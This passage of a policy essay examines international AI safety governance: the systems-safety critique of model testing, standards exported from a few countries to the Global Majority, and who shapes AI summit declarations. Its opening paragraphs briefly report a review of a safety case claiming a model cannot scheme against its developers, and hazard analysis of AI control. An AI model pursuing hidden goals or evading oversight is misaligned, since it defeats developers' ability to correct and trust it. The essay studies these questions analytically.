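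Some of the best evidence for the systems view comes from an outside review of a frontier developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In it, Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers had no adequate description of the system around the model and had to construct their own. They then found that the test settings differed from real use and that the argument assumed effective human oversight. They also thought the relevant abilities might come from the model combined with its surrounding software, even if the model alone lacked them.

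In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) applied Leveson's procedure to a published sketch of a safety case for AI control, the practice of containing a model that one does not trust. He found that the procedure could identify causes of danger that a less structured analysis might miss, and he recommends it as a complement to model evaluations. Finding more hazards is useful, but nobody has yet shown that AI developers who use the procedure have fewer accidents.

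Bengio and colleagues themselves report evidence that supports Dobbe's view. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more dependable models. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

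### Dangers that travel with the model

The welfare example suits Dobbe's argument because the agency decides how to use its model. But if developers have published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen can run it on his own machines, with no caseworker or regulator in the control structure. Safety then depends mostly on whether the model can give that help. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks.

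This is a serious problem for the broader versions of the critique. Kroll and colleagues refuse to treat AI itself as a source of disaster or to debate the dangers of hypothetical inventions, especially when this distracts from systems already in use. But cyberattacks already happen, and although loss of human control is more speculative, the engineers who have applied Leveson's method to it evidently consider it within the scope of system safety.

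Even for weapons, the danger does not depend entirely on the model's capability. A would-be attacker needs materials as well as instructions, and the Report lists controls on laboratory reagents among the possible defences. Still, a government that knew only about its own welfare office, hospitals and police could not see this danger coming, so somebody has to test the model.

Model tests are also feasible now. There are so few frontier developers that one institute can examine each new model, whereas a proper hazard analysis has to start again for every hospital and benefits office. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes system safety assessment among its priorities but notes that audits of whole systems and organisations are still uncommon. Summits that waited for such audits would have had little to offer in 2023. But a test can be easy to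 run and still prove little. The 2025 edition (Bengio et al.) acknowledges that evaluations mostly look at the model, "glossing over" users and uses, and that some test only in English.

The same edition contains the most direct answer to Dobbe. It explains system safety engineering in terms close to his own, including the point that accidents can happen without any component failing, and calls safety engineering "particularly relevant" to general-purpose AI. Dobbe welcomed this but pointed out that system safety was missing from the executive summary, the part most ministers are likely to read.

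### How far the two views conflict

The systems approach and model testing conflict less on method than the rhetoric suggests. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. Following that rule requires measuring those capabilities. In Leveson's terms, a capability test is a form of feedback, and a regulator without it has a poor picture of what it is trying to control.

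The two sides can also agree on how to read a result. If a test shows that a model can help a novice make a weapon, that is a concern in every country. A test that finds nothing is much less informative, and Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low. A model test can therefore justify holding a model back, but it cannot establish that a welfare office using the model is safe. A government that imports the test without the warnings could easily make the mistake of treating a pass as a safety certificate.

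Dobbe and supporters of a frontier focus disagree about how much of the problem an international forum should take on. The supporters can accept everything in the welfare example and still say the Dutch parliament should handle it. Dobbe would answer that a forum that uses "safety" for only part of the subject leads governments to neglect the rest. Evidence about models cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends partly on whether those governments have regulators and courts able to deal with what the forum leaves out.

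The 2026 edition moves partway toward the systems view. Its informal reviewers included Dobbe, Mylius and Abigail Jacobs, who co-wrote *Unsafe at any AUC*, and one of its core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had worked with Dobbe on hazard analysis for AI. Its new definition of safety covers more than outputs. But the glossary still defines a "system" as a model plus components such as a chat interface, and doesn't include people. Bias and privacy, where the engineers' methods might have been most useful to an ordinary ministry, are among the subjects the writers left out.

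## The case against safety standards written by a few countries

A ministry that wants to check an AI system before buying it can borrow a European risk category, an American set of test questions or a British design for a testing institute, usually without having helped write them. Critics from Africa, Asia and Latin America object to this on several grounds. The strength of an objection depends partly on how a country came to use the standard, since its parliament can amend a law it copied but not an American company's terms of use.

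### How safety standards travel

The best-known way for such standards to spread is through the European market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to make its own demanding rules apply worldwide. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes two forms of this effect. In the market form, companies follow EU rules everywhere because that is cheaper than offering a separate version of a product in Europe. This works only if a company cannot easily leave the European market or keep its European business separate. These conditions held well enough for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, that Apple and Google adopted its standards globally.

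The evidence is thinner for AI. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that the Thomson Reuters Foundation sampled almost 3,000 companies and found that nearly half of those citing the EU's AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. American companies were the largest group among them. But a company can cite a law in its disclosures without changing its products.

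In the legal form, governments use an EU law as a template. Brazil did so for data protection in 2020, and Vietnam has now done so for AI. Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, sorts systems by risk much as the EU's does, and IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls it a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". The market form can also lead to the legal one. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies selling to Europe will comply with the AI Act first and then lobby their government to impose the same rules on domestic competitors.

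Governments copy institutions as well as laws. India launched an AI safety institute in January 2025, continuing a trend, according to Chinasa Okolo's *A new writing series* (2025). Such institutes have an average budget of 10 million dollars and a few dozen staff, and they monitor frontier models for biological and cyber risks, loss of control and election interference, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). A country that copies this design can easily adopt the same short list of risks.

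Tests spread even more easily. Developers around the world report scores on the same few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Okolo notes that two popular benchmarks, TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE, rely heavily on American law, political history and culture. She suggests adding West African school-leaving exams and Thailand's medical licensing exam. Her examples mostly measure knowledge rather than safety. But *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, notes that the institute network also runs joint safety tests of frontier models. A member can end up relying on such a test even if it had no part in designing it.

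Standards bodies turn broad principles into specifications that companies can carry out and auditors can check, as Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* explains. The main bodies had adopted 3 AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The bodies still had no agreed definition of "safety". The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has done similar work on principles. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay follow its AI principles but are not members, according to Okolo and Raji's *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

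An AI company's rules apply in other countries even if no government there has adopted them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) describes how, around Ghana's last presidential election, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a self-described youth organisation that was using them to write comments on its own posts. The ban may well have been right, but it meant that a company in San Francisco decided what counted as improper campaigning in Ghana.

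Finally, Okolo and Raji complain that Global Majority governments get to "sign onto agreements after they have been drafted", as Costa Rica and Guatemala did with the New Delhi summit declaration. But helping to draft an agreement evidently doesn't guarantee that a country will adopt it. Costa Rica, Argentina, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, yet none of the five had signed it by July 2025.

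### Who takes part in writing them

The most quoted figures on participation come from the UN's advisory body on AI, a group of experts that the Secretary-General set up in 2023. In September 2024 it reported that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven members had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

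| UN regional group | Members in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

The second figure is less striking than it looks, because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers and no country outside the G7 could have joined all seven. The others were the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, and the Bletchley and Seoul ministerial declarations. The advisory body left out regional agreements, two General Assembly resolutions, and the ethics recommendation of UNESCO, which has 194 member states.

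The figure of 118 is also out of date. Since 89 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, at most about 104 UN members are still outside both that text and the original seven. In July 2026 the UN's Global Dialogue became the first international AI forum to seat all 193 members, according to Brookings. But the advisory body mostly counted endorsements, and a government can endorse a text without helping to write it. Probably more than 118 countries, therefore, had no real part in drafting the early texts.

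The objection is partly about fairness, since Guatemalan exporters have to pay to comply with a law that Guatemala had no say in. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) calls the spread of European rules "compliance without legitimacy", because companies that conform may only be managing their own costs and risks. Defenders of the Brussels effect sometimes treat that spread as a sign that others approve of the rules.

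Perhaps the strongest argument, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), is a practical one. People who want to misuse AI can move or hide their location, so rules that leave out most countries give them many places to operate from. This should worry supporters of a small frontier forum, because this kind of misuse is what they care about most.

Speakers from developing countries still raised this complaint at the UN's Global Dialogue, where their countries had a seat. Liz Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, describes the safety session in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). A delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing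 countries. However, the organisers had framed the session around interoperability, meaning how to make national rules compatible, so participants spent much less time on what the rules should protect people from.

### Harms that frontier tests leave out

Orembo bases her argument on the difference between model risks and deployment risks. She lists deception, autonomous behaviour, and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons as model risks. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse, automated welfare with no right of appeal, and medical translation into a language that nobody tested. A model can pass every frontier evaluation in one country and cause harm in another because the relationships around it differ.

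Orembo's argument resembles the engineers' case for system safety, but she adds that the people who would notice these harms live far from the people who choose the tests. She wants frontier risks taken seriously too, but objects that governments are measuring them with increasing care while barely measuring these other harms.

Segun and colleagues, a group of 25 mainly African researchers and practitioners, describe more fully what goes unmeasured. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. Ugandan police say that facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there doubt that the government respects human rights. Automation threatens call centres, which several English-speaking African countries have tried to attract for the jobs they bring. As AI companies replace their hardware, more of the old equipment may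 end up at places such as the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra, which already receives an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste.

The African paper groups these harms under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, three headings from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which it calls the gold standard in the field. This counts against the claim that the framework from Bletchley could not accommodate African concerns. But the next edition of the report dropped the sections on bias and the environment that the paper had used, which shows that people who adopt someone else's list of risks do not control how it changes.

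A list from the Global Majority as a whole would have a similar problem on a smaller scale. In February 2025 Brookings began a series in which six contributors examined Western ideas of AI safety from five regions, and Okolo's introduction shows how much their concerns differ. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon want more multilingual testing in Southeast Asia. Craig Ramlal stresses that the Caribbean should have control over data, not just supply it to others. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, writing on Oceania from an Indigenous perspective, argues that growth and control take priority over sustainability and sovereignty in the safety debate, a concern that multilingual testing would do little to address.

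### Rules that need courts, and evidence from abroad

Orembo also objects to the instruments themselves. A transparency report, a risk tier or a voluntary commitment can be reasonable in a country with working courts, a strong data protection authority, reliable electricity and a press able to expose failures. Suppose a company reports that its credit model often rejects market traders. That helps the traders if a journalist reads the report, a trader can afford to sue, and a judge can order a change. If none of this happens, the company has met the standard even though the traders still can't get loans.

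This objection is sound, but it applies to local standards as well as foreign ones. Segun and colleagues count 36 of Africa's 54 countries as having data protection laws, and enforcing those laws remains a problem whoever drafted them. The objection is a reason to prefer rules that depend less on strong institutions. For example, in the imaginary welfare agency, payment software that waits for a caseworker's evidence would protect a family even if the family never went to court.

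Countries that cannot test imported systems also have to rely on evidence that others produce. At the Global Dialogue, Costa Rica's science minister said that where AI infrastructure is concentrated, evidence about its risks is concentrated too. Testing a frontier model requires access to it and computing power. The institutes get access through voluntary arrangements with the companies. Segun and colleagues report that Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. They also cite an index covering late 2021 to late 2023, in which only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

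They respond with a five-point plan:

- a human rights approach to AI policy that puts the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with test sets in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union (AU) forum on AI safety and security

Under the proposal, the forum would have a mandate of at least ten years and would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 AU members. These negotiations could matter more than the institute, because an institute without access to the models would depend on what companies chose to show it. Orembo also wants a regional institute under the AU, since she doubts that every African country could build its own. She thinks taking part in existing talks is not enough without African institutions that can produce evidence.

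Both proposals copy the institution that the critics find too narrow, but the proposed African institute would have a different job. It would test locally developed models and study risks in the region, and would also seek the computing power to evaluate frontier systems.

### The comparison with colonialism

Several critics compare exported standards with colonial rule, though they do not all mean the same thing. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) find colonialism an illuminating metaphor for exporting laws because of two resemblances, but they do not argue that exporting laws is itself colonialism.

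One objection is cultural imposition. Colonial powers imposed their customs on the people they ruled, and AI laws and chatbots built on Western assumptions now reach people who had no part in making them. The other is hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't get their experience recognised because the accepted concepts don't cover it. A Kenyan trader whose income leaves no records may know that a credit model has wronged her, but if officials understand "AI safety" to mean weapons and deception, she'll have trouble getting them to treat it as a safety problem.

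Gwagwa and Mollema draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines domination as arbitrary, one-sided power over other people's choices. People can be dominated without noticing it. Gwagwa and Mollema add that those choices can be restricted unintentionally, so Brussels could dominate Guatemala without anyone in Brussels having wanted that power.

Shamira Ahmed argues in *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance* that AI continues colonial economics, in which workers in poorer countries do insecure, badly paid labour while the value goes to Western companies. Western governments, she says, then export their rules as "golden standards" by copy and paste. She also argues that in South Africa a privileged, well-funded minority presents itself internationally as the voice of African people. This complicates any proposal to invite more African representatives, because somebody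 has to choose and pay for them.

The comparison with colonialism is strongest where only one side has power over the other. Guatemala has no vote on EU law, and its companies can avoid that law only by giving up European customers. The comparison is less accurate about how laws spread. Colonial powers used violence, whereas Vietnam's legislators could choose what to copy. California also modelled a privacy law on the GDPR, and few people would describe that as colonialism.

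The EU is itself under pressure over its digital rules. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* reports that the European Commission has proposed pausing implementation of the AI Act, and that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on further changes to Europe's digital rules. *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'* (Kamath and Teevan, 2025) argues that the effect is evolving rather than dead, and advises the EU to seek partnership instead of dominance. The colonial comparison therefore fits dependence on foreign AI companies better than it fits European legislation, since a parliament can repeal a law it has copied but can't rewrite a model that its hospitals already use.

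### Replies from the same regions

Some of the best replies come from people who share much of the criticism. A month after co-writing the African agenda, Joanna Wiaterek and Sumaya Nur Adan published *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (2025) with Jared Perlo. They argue that poorer countries need protection from advanced AI in order to benefit from it. Their best example is a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which hit more than 20 government agencies, led to a national emergency and cost about 2.4 per cent of annual GDP. Frontier AI could make such attacks more frequent and severe. They also put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10 per cent of GDP, or $4.12 billion, which cannot be right because the continent's output was well over $2 trillion.

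The Costa Rican case also shows a limit of Orembo's distinction. An AI-assisted attack on a ministry would combine a model risk (the model's skill at hacking) with a deployment risk (the ministry's weak defences). The terms help identify causes, but they do not sort countries by which risk they should worry about.

Shared rules can also save scarce expertise. A government with a handful of officials working on AI cannot write its own definitions, tests and legal categories. Gwagwa and Mollema worry about standards being imposed, but they still want global agreement on the main harms and on essential standards. They expect fragmented rules to benefit the countries that produce AI, and think a common framework would let smaller states pool their bargaining power. This is a good argument for common rules, but not for having a few countries write them.

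Countries also adapt what they import. Crum expects regulators to watch one another and copy selectively, and Vietnam appears to have done this. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* finds that Vietnamese legislators borrowed selectively from the EU Act's structure and terms. Tran Van Son, a Vietnamese official, said the law was safer than South Korea's framework and, like Japan's, promoted development (Le (2026), in *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*). Okolo and Raji describe other approaches.

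| Text | Status | How it sorts risks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | By severity: unacceptable, high, limited, minimal |
| African Union strategy (2024) | Non-binding | By kind of harm: environmental, system-level, structural, and risks to African values |
| ASEAN guide (2024) | Non-binding | By the human control needed: little, some, constant |
| Chilean bill | Proposed law | By severity: unacceptable, high, limited, none |
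| Brazilian bill | Proposed law | By severity: excessive, high |
| Nigerian bill (2023) | Proposed law | Requires risk assessment but sets no levels |

The EU ranks uses of AI by how dangerous they are, while the AU groups risks by what they damage. A data centre that threatens a town's water supply falls under the AU's first category but has no obvious place in the EU's ranking. The AU also lists system-level risks, such as bias and poor data protection, and structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI. Its fourth category covers misinformation, threats to democracy and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

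Still, the AU strategy is not binding, and the Latin American bills, which would have legal force, stay much closer to the European model. Countries may adapt foreign standards most freely when the stakes are lowest. A government can redraft a statute or give an institute a new mandate, but it cannot change OpenAI's usage rules or a model's score on a foreign benchmark.

The hardest reply for the critics to answer concerns African governments' own priorities. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and statements from ten African states and the AU, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the AU. All fourteen strategies heavily emphasised development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's rated "high" for attention to safety, and six rated "low". Where governments discussed risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity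 and jobs, and said little about the concentration of power or the loss of human oversight.

Iluobe and Selvan consider this a mistake, because institutions and standards are hard to change once established. Their ratings are judgements about what officials write and say, which may differ from what they do. Ethiopia's strategy rates "medium-high" for safety, but its speeches rate "low". Another possible interpretation of the finding is that governments that talk about disinformation and jobs share Orembo's view of which harms are most pressing. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of her case, warning of "governance dependency" if rules written elsewhere come to shape African AI.

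However, African governments have already had a chance to write their own text. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, 49 of the AU's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. It contained little on AI safety, as Segun and colleagues acknowledge. African governments' exclusion from drafting global standards therefore cannot fully explain why those standards neglect the harms that worry Orembo. Including more governments in the drafting would make the standards fairer, but the content might change only slowly unless those governments also had evidence of harm from their own hospitals, banks and welfare offices.

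## The case that hosts and companies control the summits

Like governments, trade unions, human rights groups and academics complain that others write the summits' texts. They say that the host and the largest AI companies decide what a summit is about, while everybody else merely attends. It is fairly easy to find out who attended but much harder to find out who changed anything, and critics sometimes treat attendance as proof of influence.

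### Civil society's place at each summit

Civil society here means organisations outside government and business, such as unions, charities and campaign groups. Their access to the summits has widened considerably since Bletchley. The participant numbers below come from *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), and the description of Seoul comes from *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026).

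| Summit | Participants | How civil society got in | Where access stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | About 100 | Invitation | Very few at the second day's talks |
| Seoul | A small meeting | Invitation | OECD governments and technology companies over-represented |
| Paris | Over 1,000 | Working groups and a consultation, then invitation | Few invitations to the main event |
| New Delhi | 600,000 recorded | Accredited events and public entry | No entry on the leaders' day |

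Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Its signatories included union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, reports that the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculative risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. They wanted it to address harms such as people losing their jobs because of an algorithm's decision, or having their postcode count against them when they apply for a loan.

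The guest list supports only part of this. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 from industry, so companies did not dominate by numbers. But it includes no trade union, and the 46 include a British government research agency and the research arm of Cohere, which is also on the industry list. Two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were invited. AI Now's executive director, Amba Kak, addressed the leaders and company executives on the second day and warned them against further entrenching the dominance of a few private companies (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). According to the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, later hosts also kept the second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with hardly any civil society groups present.

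France consulted more people. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reports more than 700 participants in five working groups and 800 companies and civil society organisations that gave their views. Australia belonged to the steering committee above the working groups. In *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits the committee and the groups with having "led the summit outcomes". Yet helping to prepare the summit did not guarantee admission. The digital rights organisation Access Now did attend. In *AI Action Summit*, it welcomed the Current AI foundation but regretted that France had invited few civil society groups, especially from the Global Majority, and described civil society's role in AI governance as "ad-hoc and limited".

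India went much further. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, invited charities, universities, companies and others to propose official pre-summit events, saying these could help shape the summit's "deliberations and outcomes". The public could attend the summit, but civil society groups could not get in on the fourth day, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke before heads of state and chief executives. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, writes in the Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* that the organisers excluded most attendees that day. They may therefore have been more concerned with security and space than with keeping critics out, although they still admitted the executives.

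Some exclusions were less deliberate. Alanoca and Okolo note that the summit overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science policy director, was speaking on a panel in a distant room, in the last session of the last day, when she complained about the fourth day. People may also have been more discontented than they said in public. Data Privacy Brasil's *From Participation to Agenda-Setting* reports that some organisations hesitated to publish open letters in case it affected their visas.

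### The participation paradox

Elonnai Hickok, Shashank Mohan, Jason Pielemeier and Jhalak Kakkar call this pattern a "participation paradox" in *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*. Organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels but still largely exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. The four work for the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi, which together brought more than 400 people to an event alongside the New Delhi summit. They run a project to increase civil society participation, so they have a stake in the subject. But they also concede that the wider participation in New Delhi did little to connect discussions like the one their organisations held to the summit's decisions.

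They find four faults in how the summits work. The series has no governing framework, so groups learn the host and theme late and struggle to plan or raise money. Nobody monitors whether promises are kept, so a group that gets a sentence into a declaration cannot tell whether the effort was worthwhile. Submissions have no defined route into the final text. People from the Global Majority may find Geneva harder to attend than New Delhi, because they will need visas and Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities.

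The most serious of these problems seems to be the lack of a way to influence the declaration's text. Planning has already become easier because the hosts through 2028 have come forward, and Switzerland could pay for flights. But an Indian farmers' union with a grant, a visa and two years' notice would still have no way to get a proposal to the people drafting the declaration unless it happened to know one of them.

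AI Now asks whether civil society should take part in the summits at all. It argues that campaigns against AI companies are most effective in national politics and in local disputes over data centres, and that a summit can take time away from both. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) calls the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protection of human rights. If that is right, campaigners lose less by being excluded than the 2023 letter implied.

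### What companies do at the summits

Half of the 40 industry bodies at Bletchley had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft attended, as did the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent and the defence contractors Palantir and Helsing. Sixteen companies made the safety commitments at Seoul.

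By the Paris summit, much of the companies' news was about money. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* describes "a flurry of investment announcements" there. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Summit* recounts that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were among those announcing training schemes, data centres, undersea cables and tools for small businesses in New Delhi. The Indian conglomerate Reliance and its telecoms arm promised to invest $109.8 billion over seven years. That is well over a hundred times as much per year as the public-interest foundation Current AI, which started with €400 million over five years.

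Hickok and colleagues compare the summits to trade shows. Gupta (2026), in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, reports that government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of the 793 public events in New Delhi, and multinational companies and industry associations about 35 per cent. That leaves roughly a quarter for everyone else. Gupta, who founded an Indian digital rights group, published the analysis the day before the summit opened, and a count of organisers does not show which events mattered. He also notes, more tellingly, that chief executives had their own round table, while no union leader or human rights group had anything comparable.

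Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), however, finds nothing unusual in a host seeking deals while investors are in town. A trade fair beside a summit does little harm if the negotiators ignore it. The worry is that a government hoping for a data centre will leave anything that might annoy the company building it out of the declaration. This is plausible, but an investment announcement is not evidence that it happened.

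Critics have also blamed company influence for two opposite results. In 2023 they said it had made the summit dwell on existential risk, but after Paris and New Delhi they said it had made hosts neglect safety in favour of growth. The hosts' own aims explain this change more simply than company control does. Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, while France and India wanted investment and national champions. In New Delhi, AI executives spoke about short timelines to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), but the official agenda still moved further from frontier AI, as IAPS observed.

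Critics can answer that both agendas left companies free of binding rules, which may be what companies care about most. In New Delhi, the journalist Karen Hao similarly argued that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports "regulation" mainly in the form of voluntary standards. But governments have their own reasons for avoiding binding rules, so the absence of such rules cannot show who was responsible.

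### Who changed the text

To show that someone influenced a declaration, a researcher would need an early draft, a later draft and a record of who asked for the changes. Nobody appears to have published such a record for any AI summit. The revised New Delhi draft that reached the Council of the EU shows that the text was still changing, but not who had requested the changes.

The Seoul commitments come closest to a documented case of company influence, because a company could refuse to sign if it disliked the wording. But the same is true of any voluntary promise, and the companies' role in these was public.

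There are hints that others also had influence. Tennison thinks the few civil society groups at Bletchley visibly influenced the chair's summary of the discussions. This is a concession from the head of an organisation that coordinated the open letter, but a chair's summary is the host's own account, and governments do not have to endorse it. Mozilla reports that two of its priorities, open-source software and access to AI resources, appeared in New Delhi's voluntary agreements. India also wanted wider access, so Mozilla may not have needed to persuade it.

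Hosts can put a subject on the programme, but they do not get everything they want because other governments must still agree to the wording. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reports policy researcher Marília Maciel's view that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives for lack of strong political commitments.

### Lessons from internet governance

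An earlier meeting left the kind of record that the AI summits lack. In April 2014, after Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance, Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference of governments, companies, engineers and civil society on how to govern the internet. Ministers queued at the microphone with the other participants. According to the *NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement* (2014), published by Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, the final text drew on 188 contributions from 46 countries and 1,370 comments on a draft.

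Powerful participants still changed the text at the end. APC, an international network of internet rights groups, reports that some governments insisted on removing a sentence that called mass surveillance fundamentally inconsistent with the right to privacy. Robin Gross, a civil society lawyer, blames governments, Hollywood and ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names, for late changes that nobody had discussed. Her account, CircleID's *A Civil Society Perspective on NETmundial Final Outcome* (2014), is still fairly positive, partly because observers could watch the final drafting sessions. Intellectual Property Watch's *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than Rough Consensus* (2014) reports that civil society groups, Russia, Cuba and India then had their objections read into the record. Open drafting did not stop the lobbying, but it let those who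 lost see the changes and object to them on the record.

NETmundial+10, a follow-up conference in 2024, turned this experience into a procedure, the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which consist of 13 principles and 12 steps. Under these, organisers should define the problem with the people it affects, publish a draft, consult on it, and then report how they considered each contribution and why. The wider community should also have a way to respond if the result goes against its interests.

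Suppose a union of data labellers in Nairobi wants a summit declaration to mention its members' pay. At the New Delhi summit, it could have held an accredited event on the subject without learning whether any negotiator had heard of it. Under the guidelines, the union would submit a sentence and check whether the next draft included it. The organisers could still reject the sentence, but they would have to publish their reason.

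Most of the proposals for Geneva follow this model. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* recommends giving outsiders a formal part in writing the agenda and the outcome, for example through working groups. It also recommends that organisers publish outsiders' submissions and explain how they used them, provide travel and visa support, review past promises and set clear rules for choosing hosts. Data Privacy Brasil wants organisers to begin consultation while the agenda is still open and to record dissent.

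The UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the best-known internet forum, is a less encouraging precedent. It was established in 2005 and is open to almost anyone, and UN members made it permanent in December 2025, as CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports. But its discussions are not binding, and CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024) accepts the common criticism that it produces a lot of talk and little action. Governments may tolerate its openness because it decides so little. NETmundial is the closer comparison for the AI summits because its participants had to agree on a non-binding text in two days, and they did so with the draft in public view.

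The comparison with the internet is also limited because engineers outside government and the big companies wrote many of the internet's standards, so governments needed their cooperation. A handful of companies own the most capable AI models, and a charity has nothing similar to withhold. Better procedure would let the charity be heard, but it would still lack bargaining power.

### Whether wider access weakened the summits

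Defenders of a small summit argue that only the companies that own the models can promise not to release a dangerous one. This is a good reason to invite the companies, but it does not explain why they should organise a third of the programme or why unions should be absent.

Defenders also say that people speak more frankly in a small, closed meeting. Matt Clifford, who helped plan Bletchley, wanted about 100 attendees to keep it tightly focused, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) likewise predicted that overcrowding would stop New Delhi's main track from making progress, and suggested looking for solutions in smaller expert or regional gatherings. Privacy probably helps when a company has to admit that a safeguard failed. But a host can hold a closed meeting and still publish the agenda and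 the drafts. Kak's presence at Bletchley also did not prevent an agreement on safety testing. The frankness argument hardly applies to the leaders' day in New Delhi, which had no time for dialogue, according to Tennison.

The most serious reply is that the summits with the widest access produced the weakest commitments on frontier risk. Tennison herself thinks that the exclusive Bletchley summit came closest to concrete government commitments with real requirements for companies. But there are several reasons to doubt that wider access caused the weaker commitments.

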